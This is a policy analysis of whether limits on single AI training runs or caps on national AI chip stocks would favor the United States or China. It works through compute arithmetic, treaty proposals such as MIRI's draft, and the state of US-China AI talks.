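# Limits on single training runs versus caps on national chip stocks: which favors the United States and which favors China

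## Two ways to limit AI computing power

Training an advanced AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which specialized chips perform. Countries that wanted to restrain AI by agreement could therefore limit the amount of arithmetic used to train any single model or the number of chips each country holds. Arms treaties have set similar limits, some on the size of each weapon and others on whole arsenals.

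The choice between the two limits matters most for the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, so the same rule would affect them differently and leave them with different means of breaking it quickly.

### From chips to training runs

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia, an American company, sells the best-known ones. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and the Chinese company Huawei makes a line called Ascend. A single chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an explainer from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware. Developers connect thousands of these chips in data centers so that they can work on one problem.

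A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model. The model makes predictions about a batch of data, the chips calculate how to adjust its internal numbers to improve those predictions, and the cycle repeats, often for weeks or months. Afterwards, the same chips can run the finished model for customers, which is called inference. Specialists disagree about what counts as one run, because developers keep training a model after its first long run and sometimes use an old model to build a new one.

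Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. This is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers, that the run performs. They measure the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips in FLOP/s, or operations per second. FLOP relates to FLOP/s as distance relates to speed. The two kinds of limit differ largely because a limit on training runs restricts the total operations in a run, while a cap on chip stocks restricts the operations per second a country's chips can perform.

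AI chips differ widely in speed, so a simple count is a poor measure of computing power. Each chip is usually expressed as a multiple of Nvidia's H100, a widely used model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database, divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is equal to about 2.3 H100s on this measure, so a million of them are about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

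An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and roughly double that with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. All the calculations below use the lower figure to be cautious. A developer who trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic could in principle finish in about half the time.

No cluster runs at its peak for long. Chips wait for data from memory or from one another, and some of them break down. Utilization is the share of peak speed that goes into useful work, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a large, well-managed run. The size of a run is then:

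**training compute (FLOP) = chips (H100-equivalents) × peak speed (FLOP/s) × utilization × time (seconds)**

A cluster of one million H100-equivalents can perform 10^6 × 10^15 = 10^21 operations a second at peak, or 4 × 10^20 at 40% utilization. At that utilization, it performs about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds), so a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 29 days.

Every term in the formula scales proportionally, so doubling the number of chips halves the time needed for the same run. The table applies the formula to clusters of several sizes, all at 40% utilization.

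| H100-equivalents at work | FLOP per day | Days to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 289 |
| 1 million | 3.5 × 10^25 | 29 |
| 2 million | 6.9 × 10^25 | 14 |
| 14 million | 4.8 × 10^26 | 2 |

The larger figures need some caution because a country's chips are spread across many buildings and many companies, most of which have customers to serve. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and even they would need time to switch all their chips to a single training run. Chips far apart also exchange data more slowly, which lowers utilization. The bottom row is therefore best read as an upper bound on what a very large stock could do.

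### What each limit leaves free

A run limit is a ceiling on the total FLOP of any single training run, and it is the same for every party. If the ceiling is 10^27 FLOP, a developer with a million H100-equivalents reaches it after 29 days and has to stop the run. The developer may start another run of the same size the next day, or several smaller ones. It may also buy more chips and use them freely outside large runs, for example to serve customers, test ideas at small scale, or produce data for later models. The parties give up only models that need more than 10^27 FLOP in a single run.

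A stock cap limits the total number of AI chips a country holds, counted in H100-equivalents, but not the size of a training run. A country with a cap of one million could legally train a model with 10^28 FLOP, ten times the ceiling in the previous example, if it committed every chip for about 289 days. A stock cap therefore makes large models slow to train without ruling out any particular model, and chips that spend most of a year on one run are unavailable for anything else. The cap also affects people outside the AI laboratories, because inference uses the same chips as training. A country at its ceiling would have to divide a fixed supply between training new models and running existing ones.

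A run limit restricts the total computation in a single training run, measured in FLOP, while a stock cap restricts how fast a country's chips can compute, measured in FLOP/s. Total computation is speed multiplied by time, so a country under a stock cap can still complete a larger run by training for longer, whereas extra chips don't raise the maximum size of a run under a run limit.

A stock cap can either freeze each country at its present holdings or set the same ceiling for every country, and the two have very different effects. If one country has seven times as many chips as the other, a freeze would make that ratio permanent. An equal cap set at the level of the smaller stock would require the country with more chips to give up six-sevenths of them, while one set at the level of the larger stock would require no cuts and allow the other country to catch up.

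The date of a freeze matters almost as much as the principle. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so over 60% of the capacity in place at the end of that year was added during it. The pace has been faster. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* put growth since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year. At either rate, capacity would more than double during a year of negotiation over a freeze.

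Most published proposals set thresholds on training, at various levels, and few cap national chip stocks outright. No treaty draft gives figures for how a stock cap would affect each country, so those figures are mostly calculated from estimates of each country's holdings.

### Who has the computing power

The best recent estimate of national shares comes from Epoch AI, which found in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. The estimate relies mainly on customs records. 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns bare silicon into a usable part. Taiwan's export records are therefore a good guide to where the world's chips go.

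The American share of new computing power has been rising. It was 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025, and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures relayed by Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*.

China received about 18% of the world's chips, as 何 also reports, but those chips supplied only about a tenth of the computing power. Both figures are estimates, but they imply that the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. A treaty that capped the number of chips would therefore favor whichever country had the faster ones, which is the reason to write a stock cap in H100-equivalents.

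These shares show where chips went, not who owns them. American cloud companies often build data centers abroad, and Chinese companies rent computing power in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's separate database counts chips by owner, wherever they are, and leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total. A treaty capping national chip stocks would have to specify whether chips count by location or by owner, and the choice would change the totals for both the United States and China.

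*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier count, added up the performance of known large clusters and put the US share at about 75% and China's at 15%. Its dataset covers only part of the world's machines. The two estimates nearly agree on the United States but differ by half on China, so the American advantage is five to one on the older figures and seven to one on the newer. The newer estimate deserves more weight because trade records include chips in unannounced facilities, but the ratio is clearly uncertain.

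The worked examples from here on use illustrative round figures of **14 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 2 million for China**. Their seven-to-one ratio follows Epoch's shares, and their size is about right for early 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total above 15 million in January 2026. If the US share is 72%, a US stock of 14 million implies a world total of about 19 million, which the world would have passed in the spring if capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be roughly a third of China's computing power through 2025, which puts China's total near 2 million.

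Both figures are probably too low by now. According to Epoch AI, the American chipmaker Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as much as the entire Chinese stock in the example. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a modeling exercise from November 2026, estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad, a third of what they can use to train their most advanced models. That implies a total of about 3.6 million, including rented chips, though the numbers are meant as illustrations. If both countries' stocks have doubled, every training time in the examples halves, but the ratio between the two countries stays the same. Conclusions based on that ratio are therefore more reliable than those based on a particular number of days.

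### Where the talks stand

No agreement between the United States and China limits computing power in either way, and neither government has announced anything close to one. Their existing understandings about risk are recent and limited.

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

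Contact resumed under President Trump. After his September 2026 summit with Xi in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communication about serious incidents. The next meeting was due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither point had been explained two months later. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said before the November meeting that the dialogue would cover methods of testing models as well as the alert channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are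 Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. The most concrete result on AI concerns weapons. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should go ahead without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how anyone would monitor it. The Chinese account is more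 general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control.

It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place as a separate meeting, since press accounts of the summit describe no such session and no decisions from one. Specialists who spoke to VOA beforehand hoped for a way for the two governments to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect them to discuss comprehensive rules for AI. One of the specialists, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

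Trump's position is unclear. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An incident channel requires each government to call the other when something has gone wrong. A run limit or a stock cap would require each to let a rival check what its most valuable computers are doing or how many it owns, and there is no public sign that either government has put such checks on the agenda.

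## The case that a limit on each training run costs the United States more

Most treaty proposals set thresholds on training, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, also recommends one. The main argument for a run limit is that it applies to the step that creates a dangerous model and leaves most other computing alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments have to act before a developer trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. After that, they would have to control the everyday use of chips as well as training, which is far more intrusive.

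Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can at least estimate how much computation the training will take. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests for dangerous abilities can miss unforeseen kinds of failure. It accepts computation as an indirect measure of risk because governments can measure it and step in early.

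A run limit also sets the same number for both countries, so negotiators don't have to agree on how many chips each side owns, whether chips abroad count, or how to make allowances for the country that starts behind. Scher and colleagues note that numerical limits are common in treaties because they avoid arguments about the meaning of vaguer terms.

Companies would also keep their chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could therefore break the agreement more quickly than if it had dismantled the chips, but they accept this risk to preserve the safe uses of existing models.

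### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). Their paper contains a draft agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs would need neither.

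The ban starts at only 10^24 FLOP, which a cluster of a million H100-equivalents at 40% utilization would reach in about 42 minutes. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than that. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so under the ban DeepSeek would have had to make it with about a quarter of the computation.

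MIRI chose a low limit partly because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. It also did so because developers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, so in two years a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that would take nine times as much computation today. The low limit leaves some room for these gains, and the draft also restricts research into better training methods. Without such restrictions, governments would have to lower the limit tenfold about every two years just to hold abilities constant.

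The monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is meant to spare hobbyists and small laboratories. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach it using 8-bit arithmetic. Models trained with that much compute have appeared harmless so far, although Scher and colleagues warn that better methods could change this.

A separate limit covers post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its first long run. Without this limit, a developer could keep improving a large model from before the agreement. The draft therefore treats any new training of an old model as post-training and bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Anyone can already download many old models, so governments can't realistically stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think governments can still stop large modifications.

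Under MIRI's proposal, a developer planning a medium-sized run, above 10^22 FLOP, would have to disclose its training code and data to an international technical body and use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors representing the United States and China would be on site, and either country's inspectors could refuse permission, so each country could veto the other's runs in this range. Although both would have the same formal powers, a country with better methods has more to lose when foreign inspectors visit. MIRI lists leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of its proposal.

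### How high other proposals set the limit

Two years before MIRI suggested 10^24 FLOP, *Taking control* (2023) recommended a global cap at the same level, describing it as around the size of ChatGPT. Other proposals are much more permissive.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised in 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a hard limit that starts at 10^27 FLOP, with reporting required from 10^25. He set the limit above the computation used for any system that existed when he wrote, and he expects governments to adjust it as they learn more. His limit covers all the computation that goes into a model's output, so it is stricter than a limit on single runs at the same number, because a developer could not avoid it by dividing the work among several runs.

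The existing comparison of these figures is in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments might enforce such agreements. It reports that *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025), a plan to hold off the risk of human extinction from AI for at least 20 years, would also ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require a license starting at 10^25.

Koopmanschap and Barten attribute a strict limit of 10^25 FLOP to Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose own paper is less definite. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 as an initial ceiling, often cited in regulatory proposals, that would trigger "higher scrutiny" if a developer crossed it. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so his later reading deserves some weight, but extra scrutiny is a much lighter burden than a ban.

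The last column of the table shows how long a million H100-equivalents would take to reach each limit at 40% utilization.

| Proposal | Upper limit (FLOP) | What happens there | Lower threshold (FLOP) | Time to reach the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Taking control* | 10^24 | Ban | None listed | 42 minutes |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Ban | 10^22, approval and monitoring | 42 minutes |
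| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Scrutiny or a ban, depending on the reading | None listed | 7 hours |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | Ban | 10^25, license | 29 days |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | Ban | 10^25, reporting | 29 days |

The highest and lowest limits differ by a factor of a thousand, which is more than any plausible gap between the biggest American and Chinese training runs. Where the limit is set could therefore matter to the two countries as much as whether runs are limited at all.

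### Why the limit reaches the leader first

If the limit is higher than any run that either country has completed, both can keep building larger models for a while. The country with the larger runs reaches the limit first and has to stop there, while the other can continue until it catches up.

The length of that delay depends on the size of the gap and the speed of growth. Let R_US be the largest American run today and R_CN the largest Chinese one, and let both grow by a factor g each year. After t years, the largest American run is R_US × g^t. It reaches a limit L when t equals ln(L/R_US) ÷ ln(g), where ln is the natural logarithm. China reaches the same limit when t equals ln(L/R_CN) ÷ ln(g). Subtracting the first time from the second gives:

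**delay between the two countries (years) = ln(R_US / R_CN) ÷ ln(g)**

The result doesn't depend on L. If both countries grow at the same rate, a higher limit postpones the day the United States has to stop but doesn't change how much longer China can continue.

Suppose the largest training run is 10^27 FLOP in the United States and 10^26 FLOP in China, and both grow fivefold a year. The run sizes are illustrative. The growth rate is the top of the range in a 2024 Epoch AI estimate, cited by Scher and colleagues, that the computation behind leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. The delay is then ln(10) ÷ ln(5), or 1.43 years, which is about 17 months. With fourfold growth, it would be about 20 months.

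If the limit is 10^27 FLOP, the United States has to stop increasing the size of its training runs at once. China's largest run grows to half the American size after a year and matches it after 17 months. Without a limit, the largest American run would by then have reached 10^28 FLOP, still ten times the size of China's. The limit therefore eliminates the American lead in run size without slowing China during those 17 months.

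China's runs may grow more slowly, because the United States has been taking a rising share of the world's new computing power. If the largest Chinese run grows only threefold a year, it would reach 10^27 FLOP in 2.1 years (ln(10) ÷ ln(3)). The United States would then stay ahead for about 25 months instead of 17.

Slower Chinese growth increases what the United States gives up under a run limit, even though it seems to favor the United States. With no limit and American growth still at fivefold a year, the largest American run after 25 months would be about 29 times the size of the largest Chinese one. Under the limit, the two would be equal. The leader loses the most from a run limit when the other country is falling further behind, because that is when it would have gained the most by continuing.

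When growth rates differ, the delay also depends on the level of the limit. At 10^28 FLOP, the United States would reach the limit after 17 months and China after about 50, a difference of 33 months. A higher limit favors the faster-growing country because it has more time to extend its lead before it has to stop.

The 17 months are a projection from past growth, and China could shorten them. Its illustrative stock of 2 million H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 14 days if it did nothing else, and a tenth of that stock could do so in about five months. Chinese developers may have been training smaller models because they were short of money or data, or because they needed their chips to serve customers. A treaty that stopped American developers at 10^27 FLOP would give China a good reason to put more of its chips into one run and catch up sooner.

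The gap may also be smaller than tenfold. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That estimate is about model quality, which can differ from run size because a developer with better methods can match a rival using less computation. But if the lead in run size were also six months, then at fivefold annual growth the largest American run would be only about 2.2 times the size of the largest Chinese one. The United States would still reach the limit first, but it would have a much smaller lead to lose.

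### What a lower limit changes

A limit of 10^24 FLOP is below both countries' largest runs in the example, so both would have to cut back immediately, and China would have no period of catching up. The United States would have to shrink its largest run by a factor of 1,000, and China by a factor of 100.

The table extends the same example to other limits, with fivefold growth in both countries.

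| Run limit (FLOP) | Immediate cut for the United States | Immediate cut for China | When each country has to stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1,000-fold | 100-fold | Both at once |
| 10^25 | 100-fold | 10-fold | Both at once |
| 10^26 | 10-fold | None | Both at once |
| 10^27 | None | None | United States at once, China after 17 months |
| 10^28 | None | None | United States after 17 months, China after 34 |

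The United States loses its tenfold lead in every row of the table. The level of the limit determines when this happens and how large the final runs are. At fivefold annual growth, cutting American runs from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP undoes about 4.3 years of growth, while cutting Chinese runs from 10^26 to the same level undoes about 2.9 years. The difference is again 17 months.

These figures describe only new training runs, and the MIRI draft allows monitored data centers to keep running old models. Under a low limit, an American company could go on using a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, while a Chinese company with a 10^26 FLOP model could not legally train a larger one. The limit could therefore preserve the American lead in existing models even as it ended the lead in new runs. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, China could train a new model as large as the best American one, and the United States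 would lose that advantage.

This makes the low limit less one-sided than the table suggests. The United States would keep the lead its older models gave it, but could not legally renew it with larger runs. How long that lead lasted would depend on whether the restrictions on research worked. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match today's 10^27 run after about 6.3 years, and either country could then replace the old American models with better ones. The lead would also end sooner if China stole the models or their owners released them.

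### Equal rules, equal sacrifice and equal outcomes

A limit on each training run applies the same rule to every country, but it may not require the same sacrifice from each or leave them in the same position afterwards.

The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would shrink the largest American training run by a factor of 1,000 and the largest Chinese run by a factor of 100. The United States would therefore lose more than China, measured in orders of magnitude or in years of growth. Percentages are misleading here because developers improve their models by multiplying the computation they use. The cuts are 99.9% for the United States and 99% for China, and that small difference represents the entire tenfold American lead.

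For the sacrifice to be equal, an agreement would have to cut each country's largest run by the same factor. With a hundredfold cut, the United States could use up to 10^25 FLOP per run and China up to 10^24, so the ratio would stay at ten to one. None of the proposals compared above does this. Such an agreement would formally put China at a permanent disadvantage, so China would have little reason to sign it.

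A common limit would make the two countries equal only in the maximum size of new training runs. The United States would still have about seven times as many chips as China for serving customers and for any other work the agreement allowed. The American criticism that the limit removes an advantage and the Chinese criticism that it leaves another in place are both fair, because the first concerns the size of training runs and the second concerns the number of chips.

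### The American objection and MIRI's reply

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They also list the loss of useful AI abilities and the costs to industry and financial markets as disadvantages.

An American opponent could base a strong objection on that sentence. The United States has more chips and, in the example, much larger training runs. A common limit would stop it from using its extra chips to keep its training runs larger. China would gain a parity in training that it had not achieved in open competition, and would give up less than the United States to get it.

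The lead also protects the United States against cheating. A country whose largest run is ten times its rival's can stay ahead even if the rival secretly trains something several times larger than the rules allow. Once the two are level, even a modest violation would put the cheater ahead, so the United States would have to trust the inspections much more than it needs to today.

MIRI replies that a race would be worse. Scher and colleagues believe that developers are not on course to learn how to control a superintelligence before they build one, and that an uncontrolled superintelligence would plausibly cause human extinction, so it wouldn't matter much which country had built it. Aguirre likewise argues in *Keep the Future Human* that if humanity lost control to AI, the American and Chinese governments would lose control of their countries too. The lead also wouldn't leave much time for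 safety work, since MIRI estimates that a pause by the United States alone could last about six months.

The reply is persuasive to anyone who shares MIRI's view of the danger. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at all tasks. An official who thought the chance was far lower and feared Chinese military or economic dominance more could reasonably prefer to keep racing. Scher and colleagues recognize that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

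MIRI's argument has another weakness, whatever the size of the risk. It compares an agreement with an uncontrolled race, which gives the United States a reason to want some agreement, but much less reason to accept a rule that removes the American lead if a different rule could reduce the danger equally well and preserve that lead. An American negotiator could agree with MIRI about superintelligence and still ask for a limit based on the number of chips each country already has.

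## The case that a cap on national chip holdings preserves the American lead

A freeze on chip stocks would preserve the American lead, which a common limit on training runs cannot do. In the example, the United States would keep its 14 million H100-equivalents and China its 2 million, so the United States could go on training larger models and serving more customers. But a cap that set the same ceiling for both countries would eventually eliminate this advantage.

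### Why limit the chips themselves

Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, seal or destroy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, points out that chips can be controlled directly, unlike algorithms and data. The proposal is mainly about keeping chips from rogue actors, but the same property would help two rivals that distrust each other verify a cap.

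A stock cap also covers testing new methods and running finished models, most of which a run limit does not restrict. A country with seven times as much computing power can do roughly seven times as much of this work, and a freeze would preserve that advantage.

The evidence that chips set the pace of research is mixed. *Superintelligence Strategy* reports a correlation of over 95% between the computation used for a model and its scores on standard tests. That figure concerns individual models, so it supports a run limit at least as well as a stock cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) studies research more directly by comparing caps on total operations with caps on hardware. It concludes that either kind alone is unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods dramatically, because researchers could use their operations more efficiently or run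 their hardware for longer. For the same reason, it predicts that American export controls will have little effect on how fast rival countries make such discoveries. Caps at some of the levels it considers might still slow progress. But on this evidence, a freeze on chip holdings would protect the American lead in running models better than any American lead in methods.

Supporters can also argue that a forbidden training run takes longer on fewer chips, but this supports cutting stocks rather than freezing them. Under a freeze, each country could still break the agreement as quickly as it can today, though not faster, as it could if stocks grew. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but their own draft leaves the chips in place.

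### Proposals that come close

None of the run-limit proposals discussed so far caps each country's total chip holdings. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the enforcement policies in eight proposals and found caps on chip production in only two, those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that countries or blocs set quotas for their own chipmakers and coordinate them through an international agreement modeled partly on OPEC. They name the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples of participants, but not China. They also suggest limiting how many chips each buyer may purchase. Neither measure caps a national stock. A production quota applies where chips are made, which for most American AI chips is Taiwan, and a limit per buyer does not restrict how many buyers a country has.

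The MIRI draft would let its governing council limit the world's annual production of AI chips. The limit would allow countries to replace aging chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but not to build a stockpile that would help them break out after leaving the agreement. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and act by consensus, so either could block the limit.

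A production cap eventually limits the world's total stock, because chips wear out or become obsolete. If chips last four years (an assumption for illustration), producing 4 million H100-equivalents a year would sustain a combined stock of 16 million, the total in the example. But all 4 million could go to one country, so the parties would still have to agree on how to divide them, and the division would determine whether the American lead survived.

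Some proposals sound more like caps on national chip stocks than they are. The "global compute cap" in *Taking control* limits the computation used to train a single system. *Keep the Future Human* adds a limit, also per system, on how fast a system can run when producing output. That limit is 10^20 FLOP/s, equal to the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the MIRI draft, would track new chips and gather large clusters into monitored data centers, but its outline sets no ceiling on a country's total chips.

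The closest precedents are American export rules, which limit other countries' purchases without limiting the United States. According to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, President Biden's "AI diffusion" rule capped the number of American chips that a middle tier of countries could buy, with a higher cap for those that accepted equivalent export controls. The Trump administration rescinded the rule, and Alper and Nellis reported on a proposed replacement that would let Washington decide how many chips each country receives. These rules show that a government can write national ceilings, but the United States could impose them because it controlled the supply, whereas a treaty would need China's consent.

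### Four ways to set the ceilings

The table applies four possible rules to the illustrative stocks. No government or published proposal has put forward these figures.

| Rule | United States (millions of H100-equivalents) | China (millions) | Final ratio | Chips given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 14 | 2 | 7 to 1 | None |
| 90% cut for both | 1.4 | 0.2 | 7 to 1 | United States 12.6 million, China 1.8 million |
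| Equal cap at 2 million | 2 | 2 | 1 to 1 | United States 12 million, China none |
| Equal cap at 14 million | 14 | 2, rising to 14 | 1 to 1 | None |

A freeze is the simplest way to preserve the ratio, and it lets both countries keep the chips they already have. China would object that a freeze makes a temporary disadvantage permanent. China also has about four times as many people as the United States, so a seven-to-one American lead in total chips is nearly thirty to one per person.

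A 90% cut would preserve the same ratio, and any forbidden run would take about ten times as long in either country. The United States would give up seven times as many chips as China and still have seven times as many left. But the difference between the two stocks would shrink from 12 million chips to 1.2 million. The ratio is the better measure of the lead in training, but the difference matters more for serving customers, where the American advantage would be much smaller than it is today.

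An equal cap at 2 million would put the whole burden on the United States. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, the lost chips would be worth $375 billion, although newer chips provide the same computing power for less. Private companies own most of them. Scher and colleagues note that the American government could use eminent domain to gather chips into monitored sites if it paid the owners. Destroying the chips would presumably cost the government far more. An American government seems unlikely to accept this rule.

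Under an equal cap at 14 million, the United States would have to stop adding chips at once, while China could grow sevenfold. The time China needs depends on its annual growth factor, g:

**time to reach the ceiling (years) = ln(14 ÷ 2) ÷ ln(g)**

If China's stock grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the answer is 2.1 years. This cap would therefore affect the two countries' chip stocks much as a run limit of 10^27 FLOP would affect their largest training runs.

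A ceiling between the two stocks would make the United States give up chips while leaving China room to grow. At 6 million H100-equivalents, the United States would give up 8 million, and China would need about 14 months to reach the cap by tripling its stock. If both countries fill an equal cap, their stocks will be equal, so an American negotiator who wants to keep the lead needs unequal ceilings, like those in the naval treaties of the 1920s.

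### What each country can produce

China could fill a higher ceiling in two years only if it could get the chips. To multiply its stock by 2.5 each year, it would have to add 3 million H100-equivalents in the first year and 7.5 million in the second, and its factories cannot yet make nearly that many.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. This is an imperfect comparison of the two countries, because Nvidia sells around the world and other companies in both countries also design AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic production, so including China's other producers would not change the comparison much.

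The main obstacle for Huawei is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to a processor fast enough to keep it busy. Huawei has relied partly on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before American export controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects this supply to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire also expected Huawei to fall further behind, calculating that even if it made 4 million chips in 2027, its output would drop from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2%.

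At these rates, China would have only about 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028 and would probably not reach 14 million before 2030. The equal cap of 14 million would preserve an American lead for several years, provided the United States could keep its export controls. China would probably ask the United States to relax them in return for signing. The MIRI draft presumes that governments will approve chip sales between members. Under that provision, China could reach the cap much sooner by buying chips.

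### A freeze compared with no agreement

A freeze favors the United States compared with an equal cap. But the same production figures show that the American lead has been growing, so compared with no agreement at all, a freeze may favor China.

The American chip stock grows relative to China's whenever the ratio of American to Chinese additions exceeds the ratio of their existing stocks. If the United States received 78% of Nvidia's 2026 output, matching its share of all new computing power in the first half of the year, it would add about 18 million H100-equivalents. If China added only Huawei's 880,000, the stocks would end the year at about 32 million and 2.9 million, a ratio of 11 to 1. A freeze at the start of the year would have held the ratio at 7 to 1.

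The general formula is:

**ratio after t years = 7 × (American growth factor ÷ Chinese growth factor)^t**

| American stock grows each year by | Chinese stock grows each year by | Ratio after two years without a freeze | A freeze at 7 to 1 helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 times | 16 to 1 | China |
| 3 times | 2.5 times | 10 to 1 | China |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 7 to 1 | Neither |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 5 to 1 | United States |

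The last row is possible if China can import chips. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as an H100 but has better memory. McGuire estimated that importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. Adding them to the calculation above would give China 5.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and reduce the ratio to between five and six to one. In that case, a freeze at seven to one would have helped the United States. The value of a freeze therefore depends heavily on American export policy. Washington has since tightened its restrictions again, which makes such growth in China's stock less likely.

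China could also grow its chip stock faster through its own industry. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that the best Western chip was about three times as fast as the best Chinese one, down from more than ten times in 2018. The gap has since widened. Epoch AI puts it at nearly seven times in 2026 and expects about 17.5 times in 2027. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch measures chip speed on calculations that use less precise numbers.

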